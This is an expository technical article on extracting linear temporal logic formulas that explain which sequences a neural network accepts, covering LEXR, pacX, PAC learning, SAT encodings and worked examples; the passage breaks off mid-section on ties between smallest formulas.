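# Learning temporal logic explanations of neural networks with PAC guarantees and constraint solvers

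## Background: networks that accept sequences, temporal logic and PAC learning

A temporal logic explanation is a short formula that describes which sequences a trained neural network accepts. The network reads a string of symbols, such as characters or protocol messages, and accepts or rejects it. The formula states a condition on where symbols occur, such as "an *a* occurs somewhere" or "a *b* follows every *a*", and holds for nearly the same strings that the network accepts. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) introduced LEXR, a method for finding such formulas in which one component proposes a formula and another tests it on random strings. Temporal logic comes from program verification, and the guarantee that the formula is probably approximately correct (PAC) comes from a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The vocabulary for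 sequences comes from the older theory of formal languages.

### Acceptors and their languages

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of them. For example, if the alphabet consists of the 26 lower-case letters, the ten digits, the dot and the @ sign, then joe@mail.com, 25.net and ..@@7 are all words, though only joe@mail.com is an email address. A network that receives a word and outputs "accept" or "reject" is an acceptor, and the set of all words it accepts is its language. A network trained to recognize email addresses can make mistakes, so its language may differ from the set of valid addresses.

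*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) defines an acceptor built from a recurrent network. The network reads its input one symbol at a time and stores its memory in a state, a vector of real numbers. It starts from a fixed state, and a function *g* computes each new state from the old state and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier *f* maps the final state to accept or reject.

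The same authors trained such a network on simple email addresses until it classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. Their search for errors then found, in under two seconds, that the network wrongly accepts 25.net. Ghosh and Neider's own email network reached 99.97% accuracy on about 3,800 random test words but still accepted words that begin with a digit, which their pattern for addresses forbids. A network with high test accuracy may therefore have learned a different language from the intended one.

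Ghosh and Neider treat the network as a black box. Their method feeds it words and records which ones it accepts, without inspecting the weights or states. This suits the question, which concerns only input and output. It also avoids analysing a state space that can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An older technique divides this space into cells and builds a machine with one state per cell. When Weiss and colleagues tried it on networks they had trained on ten-state languages, it often produced machines with more than 60,000 states.

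Another advantage is that the architecture does not matter. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) trains a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) and a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) directly as yes-or-no classifiers of strings, so all three are acceptors. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contains a two-layer transformer that accepts exactly the well-formed bracket strings.

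### Linear temporal logic on finite words

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for order in time to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever, so its formulas originally described infinite sequences. The words that an acceptor reads come to an end. A variant for finite words, LTLf, keeps the syntax of LTL and changes what happens at the last position. Its formulas follow this grammar, where *a* stands for any symbol of the alphabet:

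φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The operator X means "next" and U means "until". The other symbols are abbreviations. "And" (∧), "implies" (→), true (⊤) and false (⊥) have their usual definitions, F φ ("eventually φ") stands for ⊤ U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ.

A formula is true or false at a position of a word. For a word of length *n* and a position *i* between 1 and *n*, the rules are:

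- *a* is true at *i* if the symbol at position *i* is *a*.
- ¬φ is true at *i* if φ is false there, and φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one of φ and ψ is.
- X φ is true at *i* if *i* < *n* and φ is true at *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *j* from *i* to *n*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1, and the language of a formula is the set of words that satisfy it. Networks and formulas both have languages, so they can be compared. In Ghosh and Neider's version of the logic, each position holds exactly one symbol, so *a* ∧ *b* is false at every position. The more common version allows several propositions to be true at the same position.

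The formula F a means that the word contains an *a*. For email addresses, F @ holds for every valid address and fails for 25.net. G(a → X b) means that a *b* immediately follows every *a*. F(a ∧ X(G b)) means that the word contains an *a* after which every symbol is *b*.

To evaluate F(a ∧ X(G b)) on a particular word, start with the innermost part and work outwards, filling in each row from right to left. On the word *cabb* the values are:

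| Formula | 1: *c* | 2: *a* | 3: *b* | 4: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G b | false | false | true | true |
| X(G b) | false | true | true | false |
| a ∧ X(G b) | false | true | false | false |
| F(a ∧ X(G b)) | true | true | false | false |

The value at position 1 in the bottom row is true, so *cabb* satisfies the formula. In the row for X(G b), each value is the value of G b one step to the right, except at position 4. Nothing lies to the right of position 4, so the condition *i* < *n* fails and X(G b) is false there, although G b itself is true. The word *abba* comes out differently:

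| Formula | 1: *a* | 2: *b* | 3: *b* | 4: *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G b | false | false | false | false |
| X(G b) | false | false | false | false |
| a ∧ X(G b) | false | false | false | false |
| F(a ∧ X(G b)) | false | false | false | false |

The *a* at position 1 fails because another *a* comes later. The *a* at position 4 fails because no position follows it. Every formula of the form X φ, even X ⊤, is false at the last position. De Giacomo and Vardi use this fact in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* to define the abbreviation *Last*, which is true only at the last position.

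Some papers instead use a "weak next" operator, which is always true when there is no next position. If it replaced X in the formula, *abba* would satisfy the formula because of its final *a*. The notation can be confusing, since *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) uses X! for the operator defined above and X for the weak one.

Some LTL formulas mean something different on finite words than on infinite sequences. On an infinite sequence, G(F a) means that *a* recurs forever. On a finite word, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the last symbol is *a*, because "eventually" at the last position covers only that position. F(G a) means the same thing on a finite word. A finite word that ends in *a* also violates G(a → X b), because the last position has no next position where *b* could hold.

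### Formula size and automata

The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. The formula a ∨ X a has size three because its subformulas are a, X a and a ∨ X a, with the repeated a counted once. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, draw a formula as a diagram in which repeated subformulas share a single node. Bathie and colleagues instead count every node of the syntax tree, where repeated subformulas are not shared. This gives a ∨ X a size four, so sizes from different papers are not always comparable. Counting distinct subformulas, F a has size two, G(a → X b) has size five and F(a ∧ X(G b)) has size six. These figures treat F, G, ∧ and → as operators in their own right; the formulas would be longer if these were expanded into more basic operators.

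Ghosh and Neider use a formula's size to measure how easily a person can understand it. They concede that researchers do not agree on a definition of interpretability, and follow the common practice of preferring smaller formulas.

The main alternative to a formula is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one symbol at a time. It has a start state, a rule that fixes the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a word if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. The DFA for F *a* has two states. It starts in a rejecting state and stays there until it reads an *a*, which moves it to an accepting state that it never leaves.

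A machine for F(a ∧ X(G b)) needs three states: one for sequences whose last symbol is *a*, an accepting state for sequences that end with an *a* followed by one or more *b*s, and one for everything else. On *abba* the machine goes from the *a* state to the accepting state, stays there for the second *b*, and returns to the *a* state on the final symbol, so it rejects.

An automaton shows how to compute a language step by step, whereas a formula describes the words that belong to it. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, but some DFAs have no equivalent formula. Weiss and colleagues observe that a recurrent acceptor is a deterministic state machine, possibly with infinitely many states. This is one reason automata were the natural first choice for describing such networks.

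### What a SAT solver does

Finding a small formula that fits given examples is a search problem, and LEXR uses a SAT solver for it. A SAT solver takes a propositional formula, whose variables are each true or false, and looks for values that make the formula true. For (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x, it returns x = false and y = true. For (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means that all four combinations of values fail. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, but Neider and Gavran note that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

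A propositional formula can encode whether some LTL formula of size *n* is true of one given set of words and false of another. A solver's negative answers are also useful, because they can show that a solution is as small as possible. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every size up to four and a solution for size five, no smaller formula fits the examples.

### Probably approximately correct

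A formula that fits every example so far may still be wrong about the next word. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) proposed a standard that a learner can meet with a finite number of examples, which is to produce an approximately correct result with high probability.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds ten types of marble in unknown proportions. Suppose you want to know which types there are. You cannot be sure of finding them all, since one type may be very rare. But by Valiant's bound, about 2,900 random draws are enough that, with probability above 99%, the types you have missed make up less than 1% of the marbles. The 1% limits how incomplete the answer may be, and the 99% is the probability that the sampling stays within that limit.

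Valiant used a single parameter for both accuracy and confidence, and remarked that two would be more precise. His learner might reject a word that it should accept, but it would never accept one that it should reject. The form in general use today allows both kinds of error and has two parameters, which Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls the accuracy parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ. The error of a formula is the probability that a word drawn from some distribution, the test distribution, belongs to the formula's language or to the network's language, but not to both. A procedure is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a formula whose error is below ε.

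Ghosh and Neider set both parameters to 0.05 in their experiments. An ε of 0.05 means that the formula and the network should disagree on fewer than one random word in twenty. A δ of 0.05 means that at most one run of the procedure in twenty may return a formula that breaks this limit because of unlucky sampling. This guarantee applies to the procedure, since any particular formula either meets the limit or does not.

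A formula's error, and so any PAC guarantee about it, depends on the test distribution. For example, random strings of letters, digits, dots and @ signs are almost never email addresses. If the test words are such strings and the network accepts almost none of them, the formula ⊥, which rejects every word, has a tiny error but explains nothing about the network.

### Membership and equivalence queries

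In 1987, Dana Angluin studied how to learn a language by asking a teacher questions instead of waiting for random examples. Two kinds of question are enough to learn a DFA exactly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA and asks whether it accepts exactly that language. If it doesn't, the teacher must give a counterexample, a word that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

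In her 1988 paper, Angluin uses poker to illustrate the difference between membership and equivalence queries. The learner has to find out which hands beat which. "Does this pair of twos beat that pair of jacks?" is a membership query, and the answer is no. "Does the first hand win exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value?" is an equivalence query, and the answer is again no. The same two hands can serve as the counterexample, because the hand with the twos fits the description but loses.

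With a neural network as the teacher, answering a membership query takes little computation, because it only requires running the word through the network. For an equivalence query, testing can never establish that a formula matches a black-box network on every word, because there are infinitely many words and only finitely many can be tested. Suppose the longest tested word has *N* symbols. A second network could give the same verdicts on all words of up to *N* symbols and the opposite verdict on a single word of *N* + 1 symbols. Every test would give the same result for both networks, but a formula can match at most one of them on every word.

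*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they compute the same function on all strings, even with full access to their parameters. The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary program, so a general equivalence test would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The networks in that proof assign weights to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to comparisons between recurrent language models and weighted or probabilistic automata. It leaves open the case closest to an acceptor, in which the network accepts or rejects each string by applying a threshold to its weight and is compared with an ordinary DFA.

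These proofs assume arithmetic with unlimited precision. A network that stores its state with fixed precision has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all. But even the tiny LSTMs in Ghosh and Neider's experiments, with three layers of ten units, have a state of 60 numbers. At 32 bits each, that allows up to 2^1920 states, which is too many to check. Transformers are also hard to check. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), deciding whether two transformers of a simplified kind accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the transformers.

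The learner still needs approximate answers to equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues get them by grouping the network's internal states into a coarse automaton, comparing it with the hypothesis, and checking each disagreement against the network itself. Any counterexample they find is genuine, but finding none does not prove that the hypothesis is right. Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query needs no access to internals. It draws random words, compares the hypothesis with the true verdict on each, returns the first disagreement as a counterexample, and answers yes if there is none. Angluin showed that, with enough draws at each step, this substitute turns a method that learns exactly from equivalence queries into a PAC method. Ghosh and Neider use it for LEXR.

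## The loop that proposes a formula and tests it

LEXR takes as input a network that accepts or rejects words, a region of the input space, a test distribution, and the parameters ε and δ. It uses a learner and a verifier to produce an LTLf formula. The learner, which has no access to the network, proposes the smallest formula that agrees with every label in a list of labelled words. The verifier can run the network and tests each proposal on random words.

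### Regions and the target formula

A region is itself an LTLf formula that the user writes to select the words of interest. The region ⊤ covers all words, and F a covers words that contain an *a*. Ghosh and Neider give the example of a network that accepts exactly the words made of one repeated symbol, such as *aa* or *bbb*. For the region F a, the right explanation is G a.

Let R be the network, ψ the region and L(·) the language of either. LEXR looks for a formula φ with

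L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ).

A word should therefore satisfy φ exactly when it lies in the region and the network accepts it. A word outside the region must not satisfy φ, even if the network accepts it.

LEXR explains a network within a region because the network may behave very differently in different parts of its input space, and a formula that covered all of them could be as hard to read as the network. A region can also serve as a check. For the email network and the region of words that begin with a digit, the formula should have been ⊥, but LEXR returned a different one. Many other methods explain how a network behaves near one chosen input. Ghosh and Neider decided against this for sequences because which sequences count as close depends on the application.

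Under this definition φ has to restate the region, which can make it longer. If a network accepts the words containing an *a*, the formula F a explains it and has size two. Restricting the explanation to the region F b changes the target to (F a) ∧ (F b), which has size five. For a network that has learned F(a ∧ X b), adding the region F c raises the size from five to eight. A region shortens the explanation only if it excludes behaviour that is more complicated to describe than the region itself.

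As with email addresses and random strings, the formula ⊥ can pass the test without explaining anything. The error is measured over all test words, so if fewer than a fraction ε of them fall in the region, ⊥ stays within the limit whatever the network does there.

### One round

Each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes a smallest formula φ that fits all labelled words so far, which it finds with a SAT solver. In the first round there are no labelled words, so any formula of size one will do.
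2. The verifier draws a set of random words from the test distribution. The set grows from round to round.
3. For each word, the verifier checks whether the network accepts it, whether it lies in the region and whether it satisfies φ.
4. If φ gives the right verdict on every word, the loop stops and LEXR returns φ.
5. Otherwise the verifier passes one or more of the misjudged words to the learner, with labels, and the next round begins.

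The network check takes one run of the network. The two formula checks can use tables like those for *cabb* and *abba* above, although Ghosh and Neider's prototype converts the formulas into DFAs instead.

If the word satisfies φ, then φ wrongly accepted it, so the word gets the label 0 and all later proposals must reject it. Otherwise, φ wrongly rejected it, so the word gets the label 1 and all later proposals must accept it. The label can differ from the network's classification, because a word that the network accepts still gets a 0 if it lies outside the region.

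The learner can always propose a formula, because some formula fits all the words in the list, however many there are. At worst, it is a long one that spells out each accepted word symbol by symbol. The loop may still run forever, for instance if no LTLf formula comes close to the network's behaviour in the region. Users therefore set a limit on time or rounds. If LEXR reaches the limit, it returns the last proposal without the PAC guarantee.

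### A run by hand

The counterexamples in the following example run are picked by hand to keep them short, whereas the verifier would draw them at random. The alphabet is *a*, *b*, *c*, the network accepts the words that contain an *a*, and the region is F b, so the target language is the set of words that contain both an *a* and a *b*.

| Round | Proposal | Size | Counterexample | Network accepts | In region | Label |
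|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊥ | 1 | *ab* | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1 | *ac* | yes | no | 0 |
| 3 | F b | 2 | *cb* | no | yes | 0 |
| 4 | a U b | 3 | *ccab* | yes | yes | 1 |
| 5 | (F a) U b | 4 | *acb* | yes | yes | 1 |
| 6 | F(a ∧ F b) | 5 | *ba* | yes | yes | 1 |
| 7 | (F a) ∧ (F b) | 5 | none | | | |

In round 2, the formula *a*, which means "the first symbol is *a*", agrees with the network on *ac*. But *ac* is still a counterexample, because it contains no *b* and the target excludes it.

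Several rounds involve ties, and the solver returns whichever solution it finds first. In round 3, X b fits as well as F b, and *cb* would have refuted either. In round 4, a U b and G ¬c ("no *c* anywhere") both have size three and fit *ab*, *ac* and *cb*. The word *ccab* rules out both, because a U b fails on any word that begins with *c* and G ¬c fails on any word that contains one. No other formula of size three fits the four words, so the learner moves on to size four.

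The proposal in round 5, (F a) U b, is true if every position before the first *b* has an *a* at that position or later. It is false on *acb* because the second position comes after the only *a* and before the *b*. No formula of size four is consistent with this word and the earlier ones, but two formulas of size five are: the target and F(a ∧ F b), which requires a *b* somewhere after an *a*. The solver returned F(a ∧ F b) first, which added a round, and the word *ba* then ruled it out. The formula in round 7 is the target, so no random word can refute it. LEXR also found this formula when Ghosh and Neider tested it on this problem with a trained LSTM.

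A real run might well stop at round 6. The formula F(a ∧ F b) is wrong only on words that contain both letters and in which every *b* comes before every *a*. Such words make up 6.9% of uniformly random words of ten symbols, but only 0.27% of those of twenty symbols. With the longer words and an ε of 0.05, F(a ∧ F b) is an acceptable PAC explanation. The formula and the network would agree on all 144 words that LEXR draws in a sixth round at ε = δ = 0.05 about two times in three. A user would then wrongly conclude that the order of the letters matters to the network.

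### Where the loop comes from

Computer scientists call this pattern counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It goes back to work on writing programs automatically that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues presented in 2006 in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. The programmer writes a specification and a "sketch", which is a program with holes in it, and the computer fills the holes to meet the specification. In a minimal example from *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the sketch is y = x · ??, the specification requires y to equal x + x, and the computer fills the hole with 2.

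In Solar-Lezama's system, a SAT solver proposes contents for the holes that work on a small set of inputs. A checker then looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and the solver's later proposals must also work on that input. The method relies on the empirical hypothesis that a few inputs cover all the corner cases. For one sketch of the AES cipher, the system found more than 1,024 integer constants after trying only 600 candidates. In the hand run above, six words out of infinitely many were enough.

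Solar-Lezama's checker covers every input up to a fixed bound. He points out that the proposing and checking parts are independent, so one can swap in a checker that is incomplete but fast, such as automated test generation. LEXR's verifier is a checker of this kind. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe this family of methods as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle that answers the learner's queries. They note that building the oracle is part of the solution in synthesis, whereas in ordinary machine learning the oracle is part of the problem. This also applies to LEXR, whose users have to choose how the verifier samples.

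Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the loop to LTLf. Their learner uses a SAT solver to search for a formula that fits the examples, starting at size one and raising the size limit by one whenever no such formula exists. It then checks the formula it finds with an equivalence query to an oracle. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to the examples and starts again. For six small target formulas, it needed between 5 and 11 examples each, while the smallest sets of examples that identify the corresponding DFAs contain between 22 and 42 examples.

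Their oracle has access to the target formula. It builds one automaton that accepts words satisfying the target but not the proposal, and another that accepts words satisfying the proposal but not the target. If neither automaton accepts any word, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, an accepted word serves as the counterexample. This comparison isn't possible with a black-box network, so LEXR keeps the loop but replaces the oracle with random testing.

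Round 6 of the hand run suggests that waiting for a random word to refute a proposal can be wasteful. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that instead stores all formulas up to a given size that fit the labels so far. It computes a word that satisfies either its current proposal or another stored formula, but not both, and requests only that word's label. Either label rules out one of the two formulas. To distinguish F(a ∧ F b) from (F a) ∧ (F b), such a learner would construct a word like *ba*. It uses random testing only once, at the end.

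In experiments on 36 target formulas, Roy and Huang's learner found every target when it compared all rival formulas, using fewer than seven queries on average beyond ten initial labelled words. A simulated teacher that knew the formula answered the queries, so no network was involved. Applying the method to a network raises two problems. First, the learner is guaranteed to identify the target only if the target is among the stored formulas. Roy and Huang set the size limit one above the target's known size, but with a network nobody knows in advance how large a formula has to be, or whether any formula fits exactly. Second, if the final test fails, their algorithm reports the counterexample and stops, whereas LEXR would continue.

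### pacX, the same loop for numerical inputs

The loop also works without temporal logic. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) applies it to classifiers whose input is a list of numbers, such as a person's age and working hours. The paper's system, pacX, describes one class by a first-order formula without quantifiers, which in practice is a combination of comparisons such as "age < 0.25", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The verifier works as in LEXR, but draws random points instead of random words.

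pacX uses CVC4, an existing program for syntax-guided synthesis, as its learner. The user supplies examples and, optionally, a grammar that lists the permitted forms of formula, and CVC4 searches for a permitted formula that fits all the examples. In their experiments, Neider and Ghosh permit only formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are conjunctions of simple conditions joined by "or".

Unlike LEXR's target formula, a pacX formula has to be correct only inside the region and may take any value outside it. Neider and Ghosh illustrate this with a small decision tree that classifies an animal as a fish if it has fins and does not breathe air. For the region of animals that do not breathe, pacX returns "fins", while LEXR's definition would require "does not breathe and has fins". The pacX formula is shorter, but a reader who forgets the region will misread it. All counterexamples in pacX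 lie inside the region, so their labels always match whether the classifier assigns them to the class in question.

The learner can run without a verifier. In *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Bjørner, Judson and colleagues take a fixed sample of inputs and synthesize a small program that reproduces the network's output on each. For 100 images of the digits 1 and 7, this took 19 seconds on average, and the programs compared only 13 pixels, while decision trees trained on the same images used 51. The programs are not guaranteed to match the network on images outside the sample.

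### When the loop must end

Neider and Ghosh prove two conditions under which pacX terminates. Both proofs start from the observation that the loop never proposes two logically equivalent formulas. When the verifier refutes a formula with some input, every later formula must fit that input's label, and the refuted one does not.

The first condition is that the grammar permits only finitely many formulas. Since the loop never proposes the same formula twice, it either finds one that passes the test or runs out. If it runs out, the learner reports that nothing fits, and pacX stops and reports that no explanation exists.

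Neider and Ghosh present a report of failure as showing that the grammar contains no formula with error below ε, but their argument shows only that it contains no perfect one. A formula that is wrong on 3% of inputs meets an ε of 0.05, but the first-round test, which uses 74 inputs at ε = δ = 0.05, will refute it about nine times in ten, and the loop then discards it permanently. LEXR can also drop a short, good approximation and move on to longer formulas, because its learner must fit every counterexample exactly.

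The second condition covers infinite classes of formulas. It requires that a perfect explanation φ* exist and that the learner always return the least consistent formula in some fixed order, such as the shortest. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, call this an Occam learner. The proof has three steps:

1. Proposals only move up in the order. Each new proposal fits all the old examples as well as the new one, so it was already available in the previous round. The learner preferred its previous proposal, which must therefore come earlier in the order. The sizes in the hand run, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, show this.
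2. Proposals never move past φ*. A perfect explanation fits every label, so it is always available, and the learner never returns anything that comes after it.
3. The loop therefore climbs through the formulas below φ* until one of them passes the test or it arrives at φ* itself, which passes every test.

The last step works only if finitely many formulas come before φ*. Löding and colleagues require this in their definition of an Occam learner. Neider and Ghosh ask only for a total order and suggest the lexicographic order of the formulas written as strings, which can place infinitely many formulas before φ*. For example, x < 0.1, x < 0.11, x < 0.111 and so on all come before x < 0.2, so the argument no longer shows that the loop ends.

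LEXR's loop ends whenever some LTLf formula exactly describes the network's behaviour in the region. This is because LEXR orders formulas by size, a finite alphabet gives only finitely many formulas of each size, and Löding and colleagues allow ties in the order. Camacho and McIlraith use the same kind of counting to bound the number of queries their own learner makes, which is at most exponential in the size of the target formula. Ordering by size alone does not guarantee that the loop ends for formulas with numerical thresholds, since infinitely many thresholds give formulas of the same size. Neider and Ghosh's implementation avoids this by fixing a finite list of constants for each feature.

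Neither condition promises an answer within any reasonable time. With only 16 yes-or-no features there are 2^65536 formulas that differ in meaning.

### What pacX achieved

On the fish classifier, pacX found the correct formula in 0.42 seconds, after about 130 random inputs. Neider and Ghosh then trained neural networks on three standard data sets: Zoo (animals and their features), Iris (measurements of flowers) and Adult (census records). For each they asked for an explanation of the network's behaviour around a particular input, with ε and δ at 0.05 and a limit of 300 seconds. The averages over 300 repetitions are:

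| Data set | Accuracy | Formula size | Time (s) | Learner's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | 0.89 | 6.5 | 300 | 99% |
| Iris | 0.85 | 7.3 | 300 | 98% |
| Adult | 0.69 | 6.2 | 300 | 96% |

Size here means the number of conditions in the formula. The loop ran out of time on all three data sets, so each formula is the last proposal before the time limit and has no PAC certificate. The formulas are short enough to read. One for Zoo covers animals that have no feathers and give milk, as well as those that have a backbone, lack fins and are at least cat-sized. But on Adult the formulas are wrong on almost a third of the inputs.

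The learner takes most of the running time, largely because the grammar restricts formulas to disjunctive normal form. When Neider and Ghosh removed this restriction, the learner could quickly find some formula that fitted the examples, and it became so much faster that the verifier took up most of the time. However, these formulas were much larger and tended to fit only those examples. Accuracy fell on Iris and Adult and stayed about the same on Zoo.

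## Finding the smallest formula with a SAT solver

LEXR's learner uses a SAT solver to find a smallest LTLf formula that fits the labelled words. For a given size *n*, it constructs a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some LTLf formula of size at most *n* fits the words, and derives the LTLf formula from the solver's solution. Neider and Gavran devised this SAT encoding for infinite words, and Ghosh and Neider adapted it to finite ones.

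### The formula as a numbered graph

The translation represents a formula as a diagram with one node per distinct subformula, so a formula of size *n* has *n* nodes. Neider and Gavran number each node higher than its children, so the root, which stands for the whole formula, is node *n*. Node 1 cannot have children, so its label must be a symbol of the alphabet. In F(a ∧ X b), for example, node 1 is *a*, node 2 is *b*, node 3 is X with child 2, node 4 is ∧ with children 1 and 3, and node 5 is F with child 4.

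The learner does not know the formula yet, so the labels and the edges of this graph become true-or-false variables:

- x(i, λ) is true if node *i* carries the label λ, which is a symbol or an operator.
- l(i, j) is true if node *j* is the left child of node *i*.
- r(i, j) is true if node *j* is the right child of node *i*.

The first group of constraints ensures that the variables describe a valid graph. Every node has exactly one label, and node 1's label is a symbol. Every other node has exactly one left child and exactly one right child, both with lower numbers. For each node i, a disjunction over all labels requires at least one label, and a clause ¬x(i, λ) ∨ ¬x(i, λ′) for each pair of different labels prevents the node from having two. Nodes labelled F or X also get a right child, which the rest of the encoding ignores.

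### Truth values at every position

Any LTLf formula with *n* nodes satisfies these constraints, whether or not it fits the words. Another set of variables links the formula to the words. The variable y(i, t, w) is true if the subformula at node *i* is true at position *t* of the word *w*. The tables for *cabb* and *abba* in the background section list these values for a known formula. Here the solver has to fill in the tables and find the formula at the same time.

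The following rules connect labels to table entries for a word of length *m*, where *j* is the left child and *k* is the right child. The notation omits the word.

| Label of node *i* | Condition at each position *t* |
|---|---|
| *a* | y(i, t) is true if the symbol at *t* is *a*, and false otherwise |
| ¬ | y(i, t) ↔ ¬y(j, t) |
| ∨ | y(i, t) ↔ y(j, t) ∨ y(k, t) |
| X | y(i, t) ↔ y(j, t + 1) if *t* < *m*; y(i, m) is false |
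| U | y(i, t) ↔ for some *t*′ from *t* to *m*, y(k, t′) is true and y(j, t″) is true for every *t*″ from *t* to *t*′ − 1 |

Each row stands for a collection of implications. The row for ∨, for instance, contains the implication

x(i, ∨) ∧ l(i, j) ∧ r(i, k) → (y(i, t) ↔ y(j, t) ∨ y(k, t))

for every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *t*. The operators ∧, →, F and G have similar rules.

The last constraint ensures that the whole formula matches each word's label when evaluated at the word's first position. At the root n, y(n, 1, w) must be true for every word w labelled 1 and false for every word w labelled 0.

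LEXR changes the rule in the row for X. Neider and Gavran learned from infinite words, such as the execution of a server that never stops, in which some block of symbols eventually repeats forever. A finite table suffices for such a word because the word continues the same way after the end of the block as from its beginning. Their rule for X therefore takes the value in the last column from the column where the block begins. On *ab* repeated forever, X(X a) is true, because two steps from the first *a* lead to another *a*. The finite word *ab* has no third position, so X(X a) must be false. The rule for finite words sets X to false in the last column, as Roy (2024) writes out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*. The rule for U also becomes simpler, because it no longer has to wrap around from the end of the block to its beginning.

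### A small example

Suppose the network accepts *ab* and *ba* and rejects *bb*, and the available labels are *a*, *b*, ¬, ∨, X, U, F and G.

With *n* = 1, the only node must be labeled *a* or *b*. If the label is *a*, the rule for symbols makes y(1, 1, *ba*) false, but the root constraint requires it to be true. If the label is *b*, the same conflict arises on *ab*. Both labels fail, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Adding ⊤ and ⊥ as labels would not help, because ⊤ is true on all three words and ⊥ is false on all three.

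With *n* = 2, there are 30 variables. Two nodes with eight possible labels give 16 x variables. The only possible child of node 2 is node 1, which gives two child variables, l(2, 1) and r(2, 1). Two nodes, three words and two positions per word give 12 y variables. The solver finds a solution in which node 1 carries *a* and node 2 carries F. Its y variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, are:

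| Node | Subformula | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | F a | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The root constraint applies to the first value in each cell of the bottom row, and these values are 1, 1 and 0, as required. No other choice of labels works. For instance, F b is true on *bb*, X a is false on *ab*, and X b is false on *ba*. The learner therefore returns F a.

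### Why the result is minimal

Neider and Gavran's algorithm starts at *n* = 1 and raises *n* by one until the solver finds a solution. The result is minimal because the solver has proved that no smaller *n* has a solution.

The algorithm must eventually stop, because some formula always fits. One can be built by comparing each accepted word with each rejected word and describing the accepted word's symbol at the first position where they differ. For *ab* and *bb* this gives *a*, and for *ba* and *bb* it gives X a. If one word is the beginning of the other, they differ in whether a further position exists, which is written X ⊤. Joining the conditions for each accepted word with "and", and the results for all accepted words with "or", gives a formula that fits every label. In the example this formula is a ∨ X a, which has size three, so the search stops at size three or earlier.

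The formula a ∨ X a fits the three words as well as F a does, but it rejects *bba* because it requires an *a* among the first two symbols. Neider and Gavran regard formulas that list differences between the example words in this way as overfitting.

Ghosh and Neider's version uses a binary search over *n* instead of trying its values one at a time. This works because the constraints do not force every node to be connected to the root. With *n* = 3, for example, the solver could return F a and leave the third node unused. So if one value of *n* has a solution, all higher values do too, and a binary search can find the smallest. It needs fewer solver calls when the formula is long, though some of those calls may involve more nodes than the answer needs.

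Users can add their own constraints, for example to forbid an operator or fix part of the formula's shape, but then a fitting formula may not exist. No formula without X can distinguish *ab* from *aab*, because F, G and U are insensitive to how many times a symbol repeats in a row. If a user forbids X and gives these words different labels, the search with single steps never ends.

Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, give a size at which the search can stop in such cases. If two subformulas have the same row in the table of y variables, meaning the same values at all positions of all words, replacing one with the other changes no verdict, so a smallest formula never needs both. With *N* positions in total there are only 2^*N* possible rows, so if any formula fits, one of size at most 2^*N* does. For *ab* and *aab*, *N* is five,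 and the solver could prove that no formula fits by failing at *n* = 32. The bound is mainly of theoretical interest for SAT-based learners, since an encoding with 2^*N* nodes soon becomes too large to solve as *N* grows.

### Ties between smallest formulas

There can be several smallest formulas with different meanings. Suppose the alphabet is *a*, *b*, *c*, and the network accepts *ab* and *ba* and rejects *cc*. No formula of size one fits, but three formulas of size two do:

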